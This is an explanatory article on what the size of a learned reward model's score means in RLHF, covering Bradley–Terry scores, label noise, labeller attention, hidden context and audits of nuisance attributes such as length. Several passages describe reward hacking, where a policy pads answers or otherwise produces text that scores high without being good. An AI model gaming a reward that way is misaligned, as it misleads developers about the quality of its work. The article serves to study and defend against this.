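# What the size of a learned reward score reflects, and how to keep it tied to the intended quantity

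## What a reward model outputs and what the number is meant to represent

A reward model is a neural network that reads a request and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Developers of AI systems use the score in place of a human grader because nobody can read every answer a system writes during training. A network trained on a sample of human judgements can grade all of them. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that ChatGPT made famous. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), RLHF arose mainly as a way to train systems toward goals that are hard to specify.

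A reward model should give a better answer a higher score. It is less clear what the size of the difference means when one answer scores 4 and another 2, or when two answers are further apart on one prompt than on another. Training algorithms still use these differences. The differences may reflect the quality the designer had in mind, but they may also reflect the length of the answers, noise in the human labels or arbitrary details of how the network was built. Telling these apart requires knowing how the score comes about.

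### From human choices to a score

A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes a response by drawing one token after another. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps that lower the loss, which measures error on the training examples.

Lambert divides the standard procedure into three steps, following the form that OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022. First, developers train a language model on questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. Next, the model writes two responses to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and developers train the reward model on many records of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Finally, the language model responds to further prompts, the reward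 model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model from the first step. For each token such a network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. An ordinary language model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a small linear layer in that place, which multiplies every entry of the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products:

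$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h$ the hidden state, $w$ the list of learned weights and $r$ the score (many versions also add a constant). This arithmetic doesn't give the score a unit, a zero point or an upper limit, so any meaning the number has must come from training.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss

People supply choices and the network supplies scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the strengths. If each strength is $e$ raised to the power of the score, the formula becomes

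$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers become nearly 100%, and large negative numbers become nearly 0%.

If response 1 scores 2.30 and response 2 scores 1.20, the gap is 1.10, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers response 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-1.10})$, or about 75%. A gap of 2.20 would give 90%, and a gap of 4.60 would give 99%. Scores of 102.30 and 101.20 also give 75%, because the formula contains only the gap. Adding the same amount, called an offset, to the scores of all responses to one prompt therefore changes no prediction.

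The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the person picked response 1, the loss is $-\log 0.75$, about 0.29. If the person picked response 2, it is $-\log 0.25$, about 1.39. Each training step pushes the gap toward the observed choice, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the other response, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. If 75 of 100 judges pick response 1, the 75 weaker pushes toward response 1 and the 25 stronger pushes toward response 2 cancel when the gap is $\log 3$, about 1.10. In this ideal case, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that a judge picks response 1 over response 2, here three to one. Real datasets rarely come close to this case, and the usual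 preference labels leave much of the gap's size undetermined.

A single Bradley–Terry score is not a probability. Lambert at one point describes the output as a probability that the input is "of high quality", which is a common way of speaking. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, interpret only differences between scores as log-odds. This stricter reading is correct, and Lambert's own derivation supports it, because adding a constant to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged.

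### Reinforcement learning on the score

Once the reward model is ready, the language model in training becomes the policy, the reinforcement-learning word for a system that chooses actions. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to raise the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \lambda \cdot \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Developers need a constraint like this because the score is only a proxy. Without one, the policy tends to produce text that scores high without being good, which is called reward hacking.

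The penalty is also the first place where the size of the score matters in practice. The algorithm weighs score against movement, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.

### Quantities a designer may want the score to represent

The property that a score should represent is its target quantity. Designers have at least five in mind, and often do not say which.

At minimum, reward scores are meant to indicate which of two responses is better. For this purpose, only the sign of the difference between the two scores matters. Benchmarks for reward models mostly test this by measuring accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order.

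A designer may also want to know the preference strength, meaning how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded judgements, explicitly aims for score differences with the correct sign and magnitude. Preference strength is easy to confuse with how often judges choose one response over another, which the Bradley–Terry gap measures. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the difference with two corrections. One fixes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Judges would choose the corrected version nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two corrections equal importance.

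When judges disagree, the target may be how many people prefer a response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that ordinary preference learning already combines differing judgments by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how well it does on average against the others. A developer who pools many people's labels is therefore using this voting rule, even if no one chose it. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the issue by treating the preference in question as the developer's own.

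For mathematics or programming, the natural target is the probability that the answer is correct, which an outcome reward model estimates. The model trains on individual answers labeled right or wrong and learns to predict the label. Lambert warns that some researchers have trained Bradley–Terry models on pairs of one right and one wrong answer and called them outcome reward models. The pairwise loss still makes them Bradley–Terry models, so the difference between two scores predicts which answer is right, but a single score does not give the probability that an answer is correct.

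Finally, a value function estimates the reward that will follow from the current point on. Reinforcement learning algorithms use this estimate to judge whether a response turned out better or worse than expected. Its target changes during training because future reward depends on what the policy will do next.

### One ranking, several sets of numbers

These targets can diverge widely. Suppose someone asks an assistant for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. Response A gives the right limit clearly. Response B gives the right limit but misspells the drug's name, leaving slight doubt about the drug's identity. Response C recommends a dangerous overdose. If 95 of 100 judges prefer A to B and 95 prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 99.7% prefer A to C.

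| Target quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is better (any falling numbers will do) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Log-odds of winning a comparison (Bradley–Terry score, with C at zero) | 5.89 | 2.94 | 0 |
| Average share of votes against the other two | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| How much better than C, in dollars a judge would pay | 5.10 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Probability of being correct | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
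| Future reward (one point if the user ends the conversation with the right limit) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

A ranks first and C last in every row. By the Bradley–Terry scores, fixing the spelling is worth as much as removing the overdose, but by the dollar figures it is worth a fiftieth as much. In the last two rows, A and B are nearly equal, but the value of C differs because the assistant may still correct a wrong answer in its next turn. None of the rows is wrong, because each measures a different quantity, but a reward model that matched one row exactly would look badly distorted to someone who expected another.

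Wang and colleagues give a similar example with three responses. The second is much more useful than the first, and the third is only slightly more useful than the second, yet the Bradley–Terry score rises by the same amount each time.

### Uses that need only the order, and uses that need the size

Whether the divergence does harm depends on how the score is used. In best-of-N sampling, the system writes several responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. A has the highest score in every row of the table, so the user would see A in each case. Squaring the positive scores, compressing them or adding a thousand to each would not change the choice. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use.

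Policy training is different, as an experiment in the same paper shows. Razin and colleagues took an existing reward model as the true reward and made a second version that kept every ranking but separated the responses much less. They also trained ordinary reward models on labels from the true one, and these correctly ordered between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. They normalised all the models' scores to a common scale, so the experiment tested the effect of how the scores were spread among likely responses, not of their overall scale. They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each of these reward models. The true reward rose markedly more slowly with the perfectly ranked version than with the less accurate models.

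Policy training still needs both accurate rankings and well-separated scores. When training ran longer on the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. In another experiment, the publicly available reward model with the most widely spread scores did not give the best results, because its rankings were poor.

The size of the scores also matters when a developer adds several rewards together. Wang and colleagues consider two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each with its own reward model. One response beats a reference answer 90% of the time on both properties. Another beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. In log-odds, the first response scores 2.20 + 2.20 and the second −0.20 + 4.60, so both total 4.40. Both reward models have ranked the responses correctly, and the tie comes entirely from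 the size of their scores. If one model produced gaps twice as large as it should, its property would count double.

A fixed threshold also requires a zero point that means the same thing on every prompt. For example, a company might send any answer that scores below 1 to a human for review. Bradley–Terry scores are unsuitable for this rule because each prompt may have its own offset. A probability of correctness has a consistent zero point, provided the estimate is sound.

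Training a policy can involve implicit comparisons across prompts, because the policy has limited room to change and improving it on some prompts can make it worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts the loss ended higher than it began. This shows that training made trade-offs, but not whether they were bad. Judging them requires comparing the size of an improvement on one prompt with the size of a decline on another. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model wins on two of three prompts, with gains worth 0.2 each, while the other wins on the third by avoiding a medical error, a gain worth 100. Counting wins favours the first model, even though the second model's single gain is worth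 far more than the first model's two gains combined.

Choices under risk also depend on the size of the scores. Suppose a system can either give response B for certain or toss a coin between A and C. By the dollar figures in the table, the coin toss averages 2.55 against 5.00 for B, so B is much better. By the Bradley–Terry scores, the two options are equal. The ranking alone doesn't determine which is better. This use requires the relative sizes of the gaps between values to be right, but not a fixed unit or zero. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) recall from classical utility theory in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, adding a constant to all the values or multiplying them all by a positive number preserves preferences between lotteries, and no other change does.

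### Reward models beside judges and automatic checks

Developers now use other reward signals alongside reward models that output a single number. For tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, they use verifiable rewards, which come from a program or a second model that compares the answer with the known solution. For other tasks, many use judge models, which are language models that assess a response in words before giving a verdict. Sources disagree about how judge models compare with conventional reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes judge models as more accurate, and *C2* (2026) says they perform better on unfamiliar material, but Lambert reports that they tend to score lower on tests made for reward models.

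A single policy may be trained on rewards that represent correctness on some prompts and the chance of winning a comparison on others. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) pairs each checkable prompt with a verifier for its type of task. For the rest, a judge model compares the response with a fixed reference and outputs the likelihood that the response wins. Responses with invented citations or overconfident claims receive a reward of zero.

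### The first task: write down the target and the use

Anyone who builds or audits a reward model should begin by writing down the target quantity and what the score will be used for. Skalse and colleagues make the reason precise. Many reward functions may fit the same data equally well, even if the data are unlimited, and this is harmless for a given use only if they all lead to the same result there. The theorems concern idealised decision problems and assume that people choose in the way the learning method supposes, which the paper calls unlikely to hold perfectly. A builder or auditor can still apply the same test in practice, by taking two sets of scores that fit the data equally well and checking whether they lead to the same result in the intended use.

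Suppose a team wants to know which draft reply most customers would choose, and will use the score to pick the best of eight drafts. Only the order of the scores matters for this, not the size of the gaps between them. A year later, the team decides to send every draft below a certain score to a human. The model and its scores have not changed, but the new rule depends on a zero point, which was never tested when the team was only picking the best draft. The team now has to find out whether the labels could have set one.

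## What preference labels fix about the size of a score, and what they leave open

Preference labels could not have set the zero point that the team's new rule needs. Wang and colleagues point out that adding any offset to all of a prompt's scores leaves the training objective unchanged. Suppose the model scores two drafts of a refund email 3 and 1, and a human reviews everything below 1. Neither draft goes to review. If we subtract 3 from both scores, they fit the labels equally well, but both drafts now go to review.

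Collecting more comparisons within prompts does not determine how scores compare across prompts. The older statistical theory deals with a fixed list of items, such as chess players. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) recall in *ResponseRank* that, for such a list, enough comparisons linking all the items determine every score except for one constant added to all of them. Preference data for language models normally contain no comparisons across prompts, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant. Likewise, if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the labels do not determine whether a given poem should outscore a given program. The trained network still produces some constant for each prompt, and its shared weights probably make the constants similar for similar prompts. The labels do not test that similarity, which comes from the starting weights and the course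 of training.

### One choice rate, many scales

The labels do constrain the gap between two responses to one prompt, but only in units of noise. Suppose a reader values the responses at $v_1$ and $v_2$ and picks whichever seems better at that moment, with a random error in each impression. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with noise level $s$, then

$$P(\text{reader picks } y_1) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{v_1 - v_2}{s}\right)$$

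If two options truly differ by 2 and the noise level is 2, the better one is chosen with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. A true difference of 1 with a noise level of 1 gives the same probability, so however many times the choice is repeated, the labels can reveal only the ratio of the difference to the noise.

Market researchers met this problem decades before anyone trained a reward model on text. Bradley–Terry is a type of logit model, and Swait and Louviere (1993) pointed out in *The Role of the Scale Parameter* that the unit of utility in a logit model is inversely related to the variance of the errors, and that their field did not generally recognise this. Two groups of shoppers with the same tastes will therefore produce coefficients of different sizes if one group chooses more carelessly. Choice modellers have since argued over how much of the apparent variation in people's tastes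 is variation in noise, and even models that allow for both may fail to separate them.

If the noise level is the same everywhere, every gap is the true difference divided by one common number. The ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps are preserved, and a developer can absorb the factor into the KL coefficient. If the noise level varies between prompts, the relative sizes of the gaps are distorted. Suppose doctors label the medical prompts with a noise level of 0.5, and hurried readers label the poetry prompts with a noise level of 2. An improvement worth 1 unit on either subject becomes a gap of 2 on the medical prompts and 0.5 on the poetry prompts, so policy training treats the medical improvement as four times as valuable. This factor of four reflects only how carefully each group labelled, even if it happens to match what the developer wants.

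### With one label per pair, the training run sets the size

In the earlier example, 75 of 100 judges picked one response, so the choice rate was known and the loss was lowest at a score gap of 1.10. Large preference datasets typically contain each comparison only once, so there is no opposing label from a second judge to limit the gap. The loss on a single label keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.0067 at a gap of 5, and approaches zero without reaching it.

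Statisticians call a preference dataset separable if some assignment of scores puts every chosen response above its rejected partner. Doubling all those scores lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. No finite scores minimise the loss, so the labels do not determine how large the scores should be. The size of the gaps between chosen and rejected scores then depends on when training stopped and on what limited the scores' growth.

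The size of the gap between two scores depends on when training stops. In a simplified case, training on one labeled pair adjusts the gap directly, starting from zero and taking many tiny steps. If the amount of training is the number of steps times the step size, the gap is about 2.2 after 10 units, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in training adds roughly 2.3 to the gap, although the label stays the same. A real network instead adjusts weights shared across pairs, and can also widen a gap by lengthening the hidden states, so the gap grows at different rates for different pairs.

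Regularisation, a penalty that keeps scores or weights small, stops the growth, but the size of the scores then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. *Distributional Preference Learning* adds a penalty on the squared scores because the loss may have no minimum without it. With this penalty, the score gap for a single pair with a single label settles at 2.1 if the penalty coefficient is 0.1, and at 3.9 if it is 0.01. The penalty also sets an offset by centring the two scores on zero, but this offset is the same whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

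None of this changes the order of the two responses, so a developer who only picks the best of several drafts may never notice the problem. But the size of the gap came from one person's label and the training schedule, so a gap of 5 doesn't show that 99.3% of people would agree with that label.

### Three ways to reach 75%

Collecting many labels for every pair would stop the runaway growth, but the resulting gap could still have several explanations. Suppose a large number of readers compare responses A and B, and 75% choose A, which gives a fitted gap of 1.10. Every reader might mildly prefer A but not choose it every time. Readers might instead hold firm and opposite views, with three quarters strongly preferring A and one quarter strongly preferring B. Or B might contain a decisive flaw that half the readers notice, while the other half see no difference and guess. In that case, A gets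 50% of the choices from readers who notice the flaw and another 25% from those who guess, since they split evenly.

| Source of the 75% | Average true difference | Chance that one reader, asked twice, chooses the same response | Share choosing A once every reader knows of any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly prefers A | Small, in favour of A | 62.5% | 75% |
| Readers hold strong, opposed views | Depends on the strengths, and can favour B | 100% | 75% |
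| Half notice a decisive flaw in B | Large, in favour of A | 75% | 100% |

A sensible developer would respond differently in each case. If readers share a mild preference for A, training should push the policy slightly toward A. If readers hold opposed views, the policy may need to give different people different answers, or ask what the user wants. If B has a decisive flaw, the policy should almost never produce it. The reward model gives the same gap of 1.10 in every case. Asking the same readers again would distinguish the cases, as the table shows, but a pool of anonymous single labels contains no such repeats.

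When people disagree, the average can favour B even though most of them prefer A, because a vote doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an option. If three voters in four value A 1 unit more than B, and the fourth values B 4 units more than A, B loses the vote but is worth 0.25 units more on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that the same thing can happen within one person. Someone whose valuations fluctuate may usually find A slightly better and occasionally find B much better, and so choose A most of the time while valuing B more on average.

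The three economists conclude that, without some assumption about the noise, an analyst can learn nothing about preferences from choices, not even which option someone prefers. The analyst also can't check the assumption against the choices alone, because nobody observes the utilities. The economists mention an earlier study of choices under risk in which the assumption determined whether rival theories fit the data better than expected utility theory. The rivals did better when the noise was assumed to be the same in every choice, but not when the same data were analysed with noise that could vary.

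### A default, an attention level and a true difference

The reader who misses the flaw in B deserves a model of their own, since AI systems increasingly write answers whose faults are hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes one with three ingredients:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing response 1} = \eta + \beta \cdot \Delta^*$$

The true difference $\Delta^*$ is how much better response 1 is than response 2, as judged by someone who has considered everything relevant. The attention level $\beta \ge 0$ is how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default $\eta$ covers anything that influences the choice regardless of merit, such as presentation order or a familiar format. All three may vary from pair to pair.

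The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which each bit of information takes effort to acquire and people stop looking when more information is no longer worth the effort. In that theory $\beta$ is one divided by the effort per bit. Xing says the theory motivates the formula but does not strictly imply it for ordinary choice rates, so it is best to treat the formula as a convenient description.

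The log-odds of 1.10 could now come from a true difference of 1.10 at an attention level of 1, or from a true difference of 11 at an attention level of 0.1. With no attention and a default of 1.10, the true difference could be anything, including a large one in favour of the losing response. An even split is just as ambiguous, because the two responses may be equally good or one may have a serious fault that readers missed. Xing calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden", and advises particular suspicion of near-even votes on pairs where safety is at stake.

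Low attention also increases the number of labels needed, because the information one label carries about the true difference falls with the square of $\beta$. Xing's lower bound for deciding whether the true difference is +1 or −1, with at most a 5% chance of error, is 4 labels at an attention level of 1 and 325 at 0.1. At zero attention, no number of labels is enough. A project that buys ten times as many hurried labels may therefore learn less than one that pays a few people to read carefully.

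If there is no default and attention is the same on every pair, the fitted scores are the true values times $\beta$. This changes only the common scale, so it does no damage. A default that acts like a fixed bonus for each response, such as a general liking for a familiar format, is worse. Bradley–Terry scores can represent this bonus perfectly, so the fit looks excellent even though the scores contain the true value plus the bonus.

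### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Attention that varies between pairs can produce choice rates that no set of scores can reproduce, because a single score per response forces the log-odds to add up. If A beats B with log-odds of 1 and B beats C with log-odds of 1, then A must beat C with log-odds of 2. Xing proves that scores reproducing a set of choice rates exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop, such as A over B, B over C, C over A.

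Xing's main example fails this condition. Three responses have true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and readers have no defaults. The fault in C is obvious next to B, but for some reason readers hardly notice what separates A from the other two. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over either B or C, and 2 for B over C. A therefore wins 60% of its votes against each of the others, and B wins 88% against C. The majority picks the better response in every pair. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2.

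Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these rates, with the three pairs equally common, gives 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that readers will choose B over A slightly more than half the time, although 60% chose A. More data would not change this, because the fit already uses the exact choice rates.

The reversal occurs because Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count, or average win rate, when all pairs are equally common. A's average win rate against the other two is 60%, and B's is 64% because it beats C so often. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs were compared as well as on the readers' opinions. Without the comparisons between B and C, the same readers would have produced scores of 0.4 for A and 0 for B and C, putting A first.

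In this example, counting majorities gives the right order, but no fitting method can recover the sizes of the true values from the choices alone. Xing shows that if there are no defaults, any true values that agree with the direction of every majority fit the data perfectly, given suitable attention levels. Values of 2, 1 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 100, 1 and 0. If defaults can also vary freely, any true values will fit, in any order. A larger network or more labels of the same sort would not help, because the competing explanations predict identical choices. An analyst could choose between them by using a Bayesian prior, an assumption made beforehand about which values are likely, but the prior would then determine the choice.

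This theorem is strong, but it assumes a very permissive model. Attention and defaults can take any value on every pair, so they can explain anything. The theorem therefore doesn't show that real labels are worthless. How much real labels can tell us depends on how much attention and defaults actually vary.

### How much attention varies in practice

One of Xing's two datasets comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons among 64 models, dropped the ties (31%), and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

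The test measures the share of the squared log-odds that comes from loops no set of scores can reproduce. Random variation in the votes creates some loops even when scores fit perfectly, so Xing generated 2,000 artificial datasets from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The share was 4.2% in the real data and averaged 2.5% in the artificial datasets, 95% of which were below 3.5%. So a single score per model is not quite enough to explain the votes ($p = 0.008$).

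The best Bradley–Terry scores lose only 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed choice rates, and part of that loss is sampling noise. Xing estimates that the real misfit is closer to 0.0013 bits. The result also weakens to $p = 0.06$ when ties count as half a win for each side. Xing notes that pooling votes from many people and prompts could create the same loops without any inattention. The study is fair evidence that Bradley–Terry scores work well for ranking models. It is weaker evidence that the scores are undistorted, because a bonus for pleasant formatting that every voter shared would create no loops.

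The attention level can be measured directly in the other dataset because the experimenter knew the true difference in quality. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The difference in quality varied in fixed steps from −3 to 3. Pooled over all participants, each step added 1.14 to the log-odds of a correct choice. For individual participants, this increase ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so with a difference of one step, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. For the same bars, a reward model trained on the most sensitive participant's choices would have score gaps six times as large as one trained on the least sensitive participant's.

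A single choice in this experiment carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better and 0.0001 bits about how much better it was (response times carried more). One additional second of looking at a bar, relative to the other, went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, close to the effect of a full step of quality. Xing notes that people may look longer at the bar they are already about to choose, so the looking may not have caused the choice. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, but readers of long technical answers probably vary in sensitivity at least as much as people looking at two bars.

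### Labellers who judge by different standards

A choice rate can also mislead when labellers hold opposed views. *Distributional Preference Learning* treats this as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the labeller's identity, the instruction the labeller followed, and the day of the week.

The paper's opening example is a college admissions assistant that learns from its customers' preferences. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose information about the grant is worth −1 unit to each of the 80% who do not need it and 20 units to each of the other 20%. On average, including it is worth 3.2 units. But 80% of customers vote against it, so the Bradley–Terry gap is −1.39, and would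 still be −1.39 if the benefit were 2,000 units.

The paper also shows why the Borda count loses the intensity of people's preferences. The count equals the average, across people, of the response's percentile among everything each person could have received. Percentiles compress extreme values, so however much a student needs the grant, the information can rank no higher than the top of that student's list. Whether this is bad depends on the case. Here it keeps the strength of the low-income students' need from counting, but it would also limit the influence of a small group with extreme and dangerous wishes.

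The fitted scores still rank responses by average utility if the deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, except with some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about, say, a list of application deadlines. The paper proves that without such a condition, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited data.

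An experiment with real labels shows the effect on a reward model. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some labellers chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the less harmful one. Researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both. They then used each model to score a safe and a harmful response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a system into harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The combined model's training data did not record which standard each label followed, so its score blends the two standards in proportions that nobody chose.

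The researchers also trained models that predict a mean and a spread for each response instead of a single score, and calculated what share of the variation the responses themselves explained. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The method thus detected a conflict that the researchers already knew was there. The general problem remains, because the predicted choice rate in such a model still depends on a ratio, the difference between the means divided by the combined spread. Only the assumed bell shape and the way the network generalises across pairs can separate a small difference from a wide spread. A low share is a good reason to read the examples, but it does not establish what the labellers disagreed about.

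### The case that ordinary training learns strength anyway

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that if labels leave so much open, it is puzzling that reward models work as well as they do. If the learned score differences were arbitrary apart from their signs, training a policy on them should go badly, but it often goes well. They make this argument even though they propose a method that adds information about preference strength.

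Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can determine more about a reward than perfect ones. Someone who never makes a mistake picks the better option however large or small the difference in reward, so their choices determine only the order of the options. If someone errs more often on close calls, their error rate also depends on the size of the difference. When the errors follow the logistic rule at a known noise level, and the data contain every pair many times over, the choice rates determine the size of the differences as well as the order.

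In one version of the theorem, preference labels even fix the zero point of the score, because people may compare any stretch of behaviour with doing nothing. Labels that compare two answers to the same prompt don't include that comparison. Skalse and colleagues also stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and say that many other forms would not preserve the information about size.

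When a dataset has only one label per pair, the network can partly make up for the missing labels. Suppose a thousand different prompts each come with a concise answer and a rambling one, both correct, and one person labels each pair. The concise answer wins 750 times. If the network gives all thousand pairs the same gap in score, the loss is lowest when that gap is 1.10, just as it was for many judges of a single pair. Kaufmann and colleagues credit this smoothness, the tendency of a network to give similar outputs for similar inputs, with keeping the gaps finite and meaningful. Using a single scoring function also helps, because a score that fits one comparison has to fit the others in which similar responses appear.

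The experiment tested the claim on artificial data with known true utilities. A small network trained in the ordinary way on choices alone produced score differences whose sizes correlated with the true utility differences in every condition. In one condition, the choices contained no errors, so the error rate gave no information about preference strength. Whatever the network learned about size there must have come from fitting one smooth function to many overlapping comparisons. In the conditions with noise, the noise followed the same rule for all pairs. The experiment therefore supports the optimistic case when its main assumption holds, but doesn't show what happens when readers miss flaws.

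Despite this smoothness, a large network that trains long enough can fit the 250 exceptions one by one, and the gaps then grow in both directions as they do on separable data. Kaufmann and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between texts. Two passes through the data gave better accuracy on held-out MultiPref comparisons, but three passes did better on an external benchmark. They suspect that the third pass taught the network something transferable but also made it overfit. If so, no stopping point is best on every test, and the size of the gaps will depend on which test the developer used to choose when to stop. Kaufmann and colleagues call the strength learned in this way indirect and possibly weak.

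### What each assumption buys

The two sides disagree more about how noise behaves in real labels than about the mathematics. The table shows what a developer could infer about two responses to one prompt under each assumption, if the choice rates were known exactly. The first three rows follow the reasoning of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues.

| Assumption about the noise | What the choice rates then determine |
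|---|---|
| None | Nothing, not even which response is better |
| Symmetric around the true difference in each pair | Which response is better, for every pair that people compared |
| The same distribution in every pair, of unknown shape | Also which of two differences is larger, since a higher choice rate means a larger difference |
| Logistic, with the same unknown level in every pair | The sizes of all differences, up to one common factor |
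| Logistic, with the same known level in every pair | The sizes of all differences in the original units |

No row of the table gives the offset between prompts. The rows describe what a careful analyst could work out from the choice rates, and a Bradley–Terry fit does not always recover that much. In Xing's example, the fitted order is wrong even though the noise is symmetric and the majority choice is correct for every pair.

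Inferring the size of a score difference from choice rates depends mainly on the assumption that the noise is the same in every pair, which easily fails. Readers spot a spelling mistake at once, so their choices contain hardly any noise, while a subtle dosage error can produce a choice rate near 50% even though it matters far more. Graded labels can sometimes separate importance from ease of detection, which plain choices can't do.

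Ordinary training is most likely to give scores a meaningful size when the same few people label all the data under one instruction and any reader can easily judge each response. Early stopping or the penalty must also keep the network from fitting individual labels. The attention model and the hidden-context results describe the opposite situation, in which hurried readers judge long answers with errors that are hard to spot, and labels made under several instructions are pooled. A single dataset can contain both situations if it mixes, for example, short factual questions with requests for legal advice, so a gap of 1.10 may be a sound estimate on one prompt and nearly meaningless on the next.

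## Testing what the size of a score tracks

A developer has to test the trained reward model to find out whether a gap of 1.10 means anything. Pairwise accuracy, the most common test, can't show this because it depends only on which item in each pair scores higher. If one model separates every pair by 0.01, and another separates some pairs by 0.01 and others by 10, their accuracy is identical as long as they order every pair the same way.

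In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. On most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score the one correct response above three wrong ones. The researchers used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picked responses. They also trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. One reward model with a benchmark score of 72.9 produced a policy that averaged 54.5 on nine tasks, barely above the starting policy's 54.1. Another, with a benchmark score of 55.6, produced the best policy, which averaged 60.7.

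Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to starting the high-scoring reward model and the policy from differently trained versions of the same language model. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that gaps of the wrong size between scores were to blame. Razin and colleagues provide better evidence about size, because in their experiment a perfectly ranked but compressed reward trained a policy slowly. Both results mean that a developer who plans to train a policy needs to know more about a reward model than its accuracy.

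### Edit one attribute and hold the content fixed

An auditor can start with nuisance attributes, such as length. The auditor changes one attribute of a response, leaves everything else alone, and compares the scores of the two versions. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the prompt's offset cancels.

Scores have no unit, so the change in score needs something to compare it with. In an invented example, an auditor collects prompts that each have a good and a bad answer, and the good answers score 1.2 higher on average. The auditor then pads the bad answers with sentences that repeat what they already say, and their scores rise by 0.4, a third of that gap. The predicted chance that a judge picks the good answer falls from 77% to 69%. If each further round adds another 0.4, the bad answers will score as high as the good ones after three rounds, and a policy can learn to pad far more easily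 than to answer correctly. The auditor should test the second and third rounds too, because the effect may shrink or grow.

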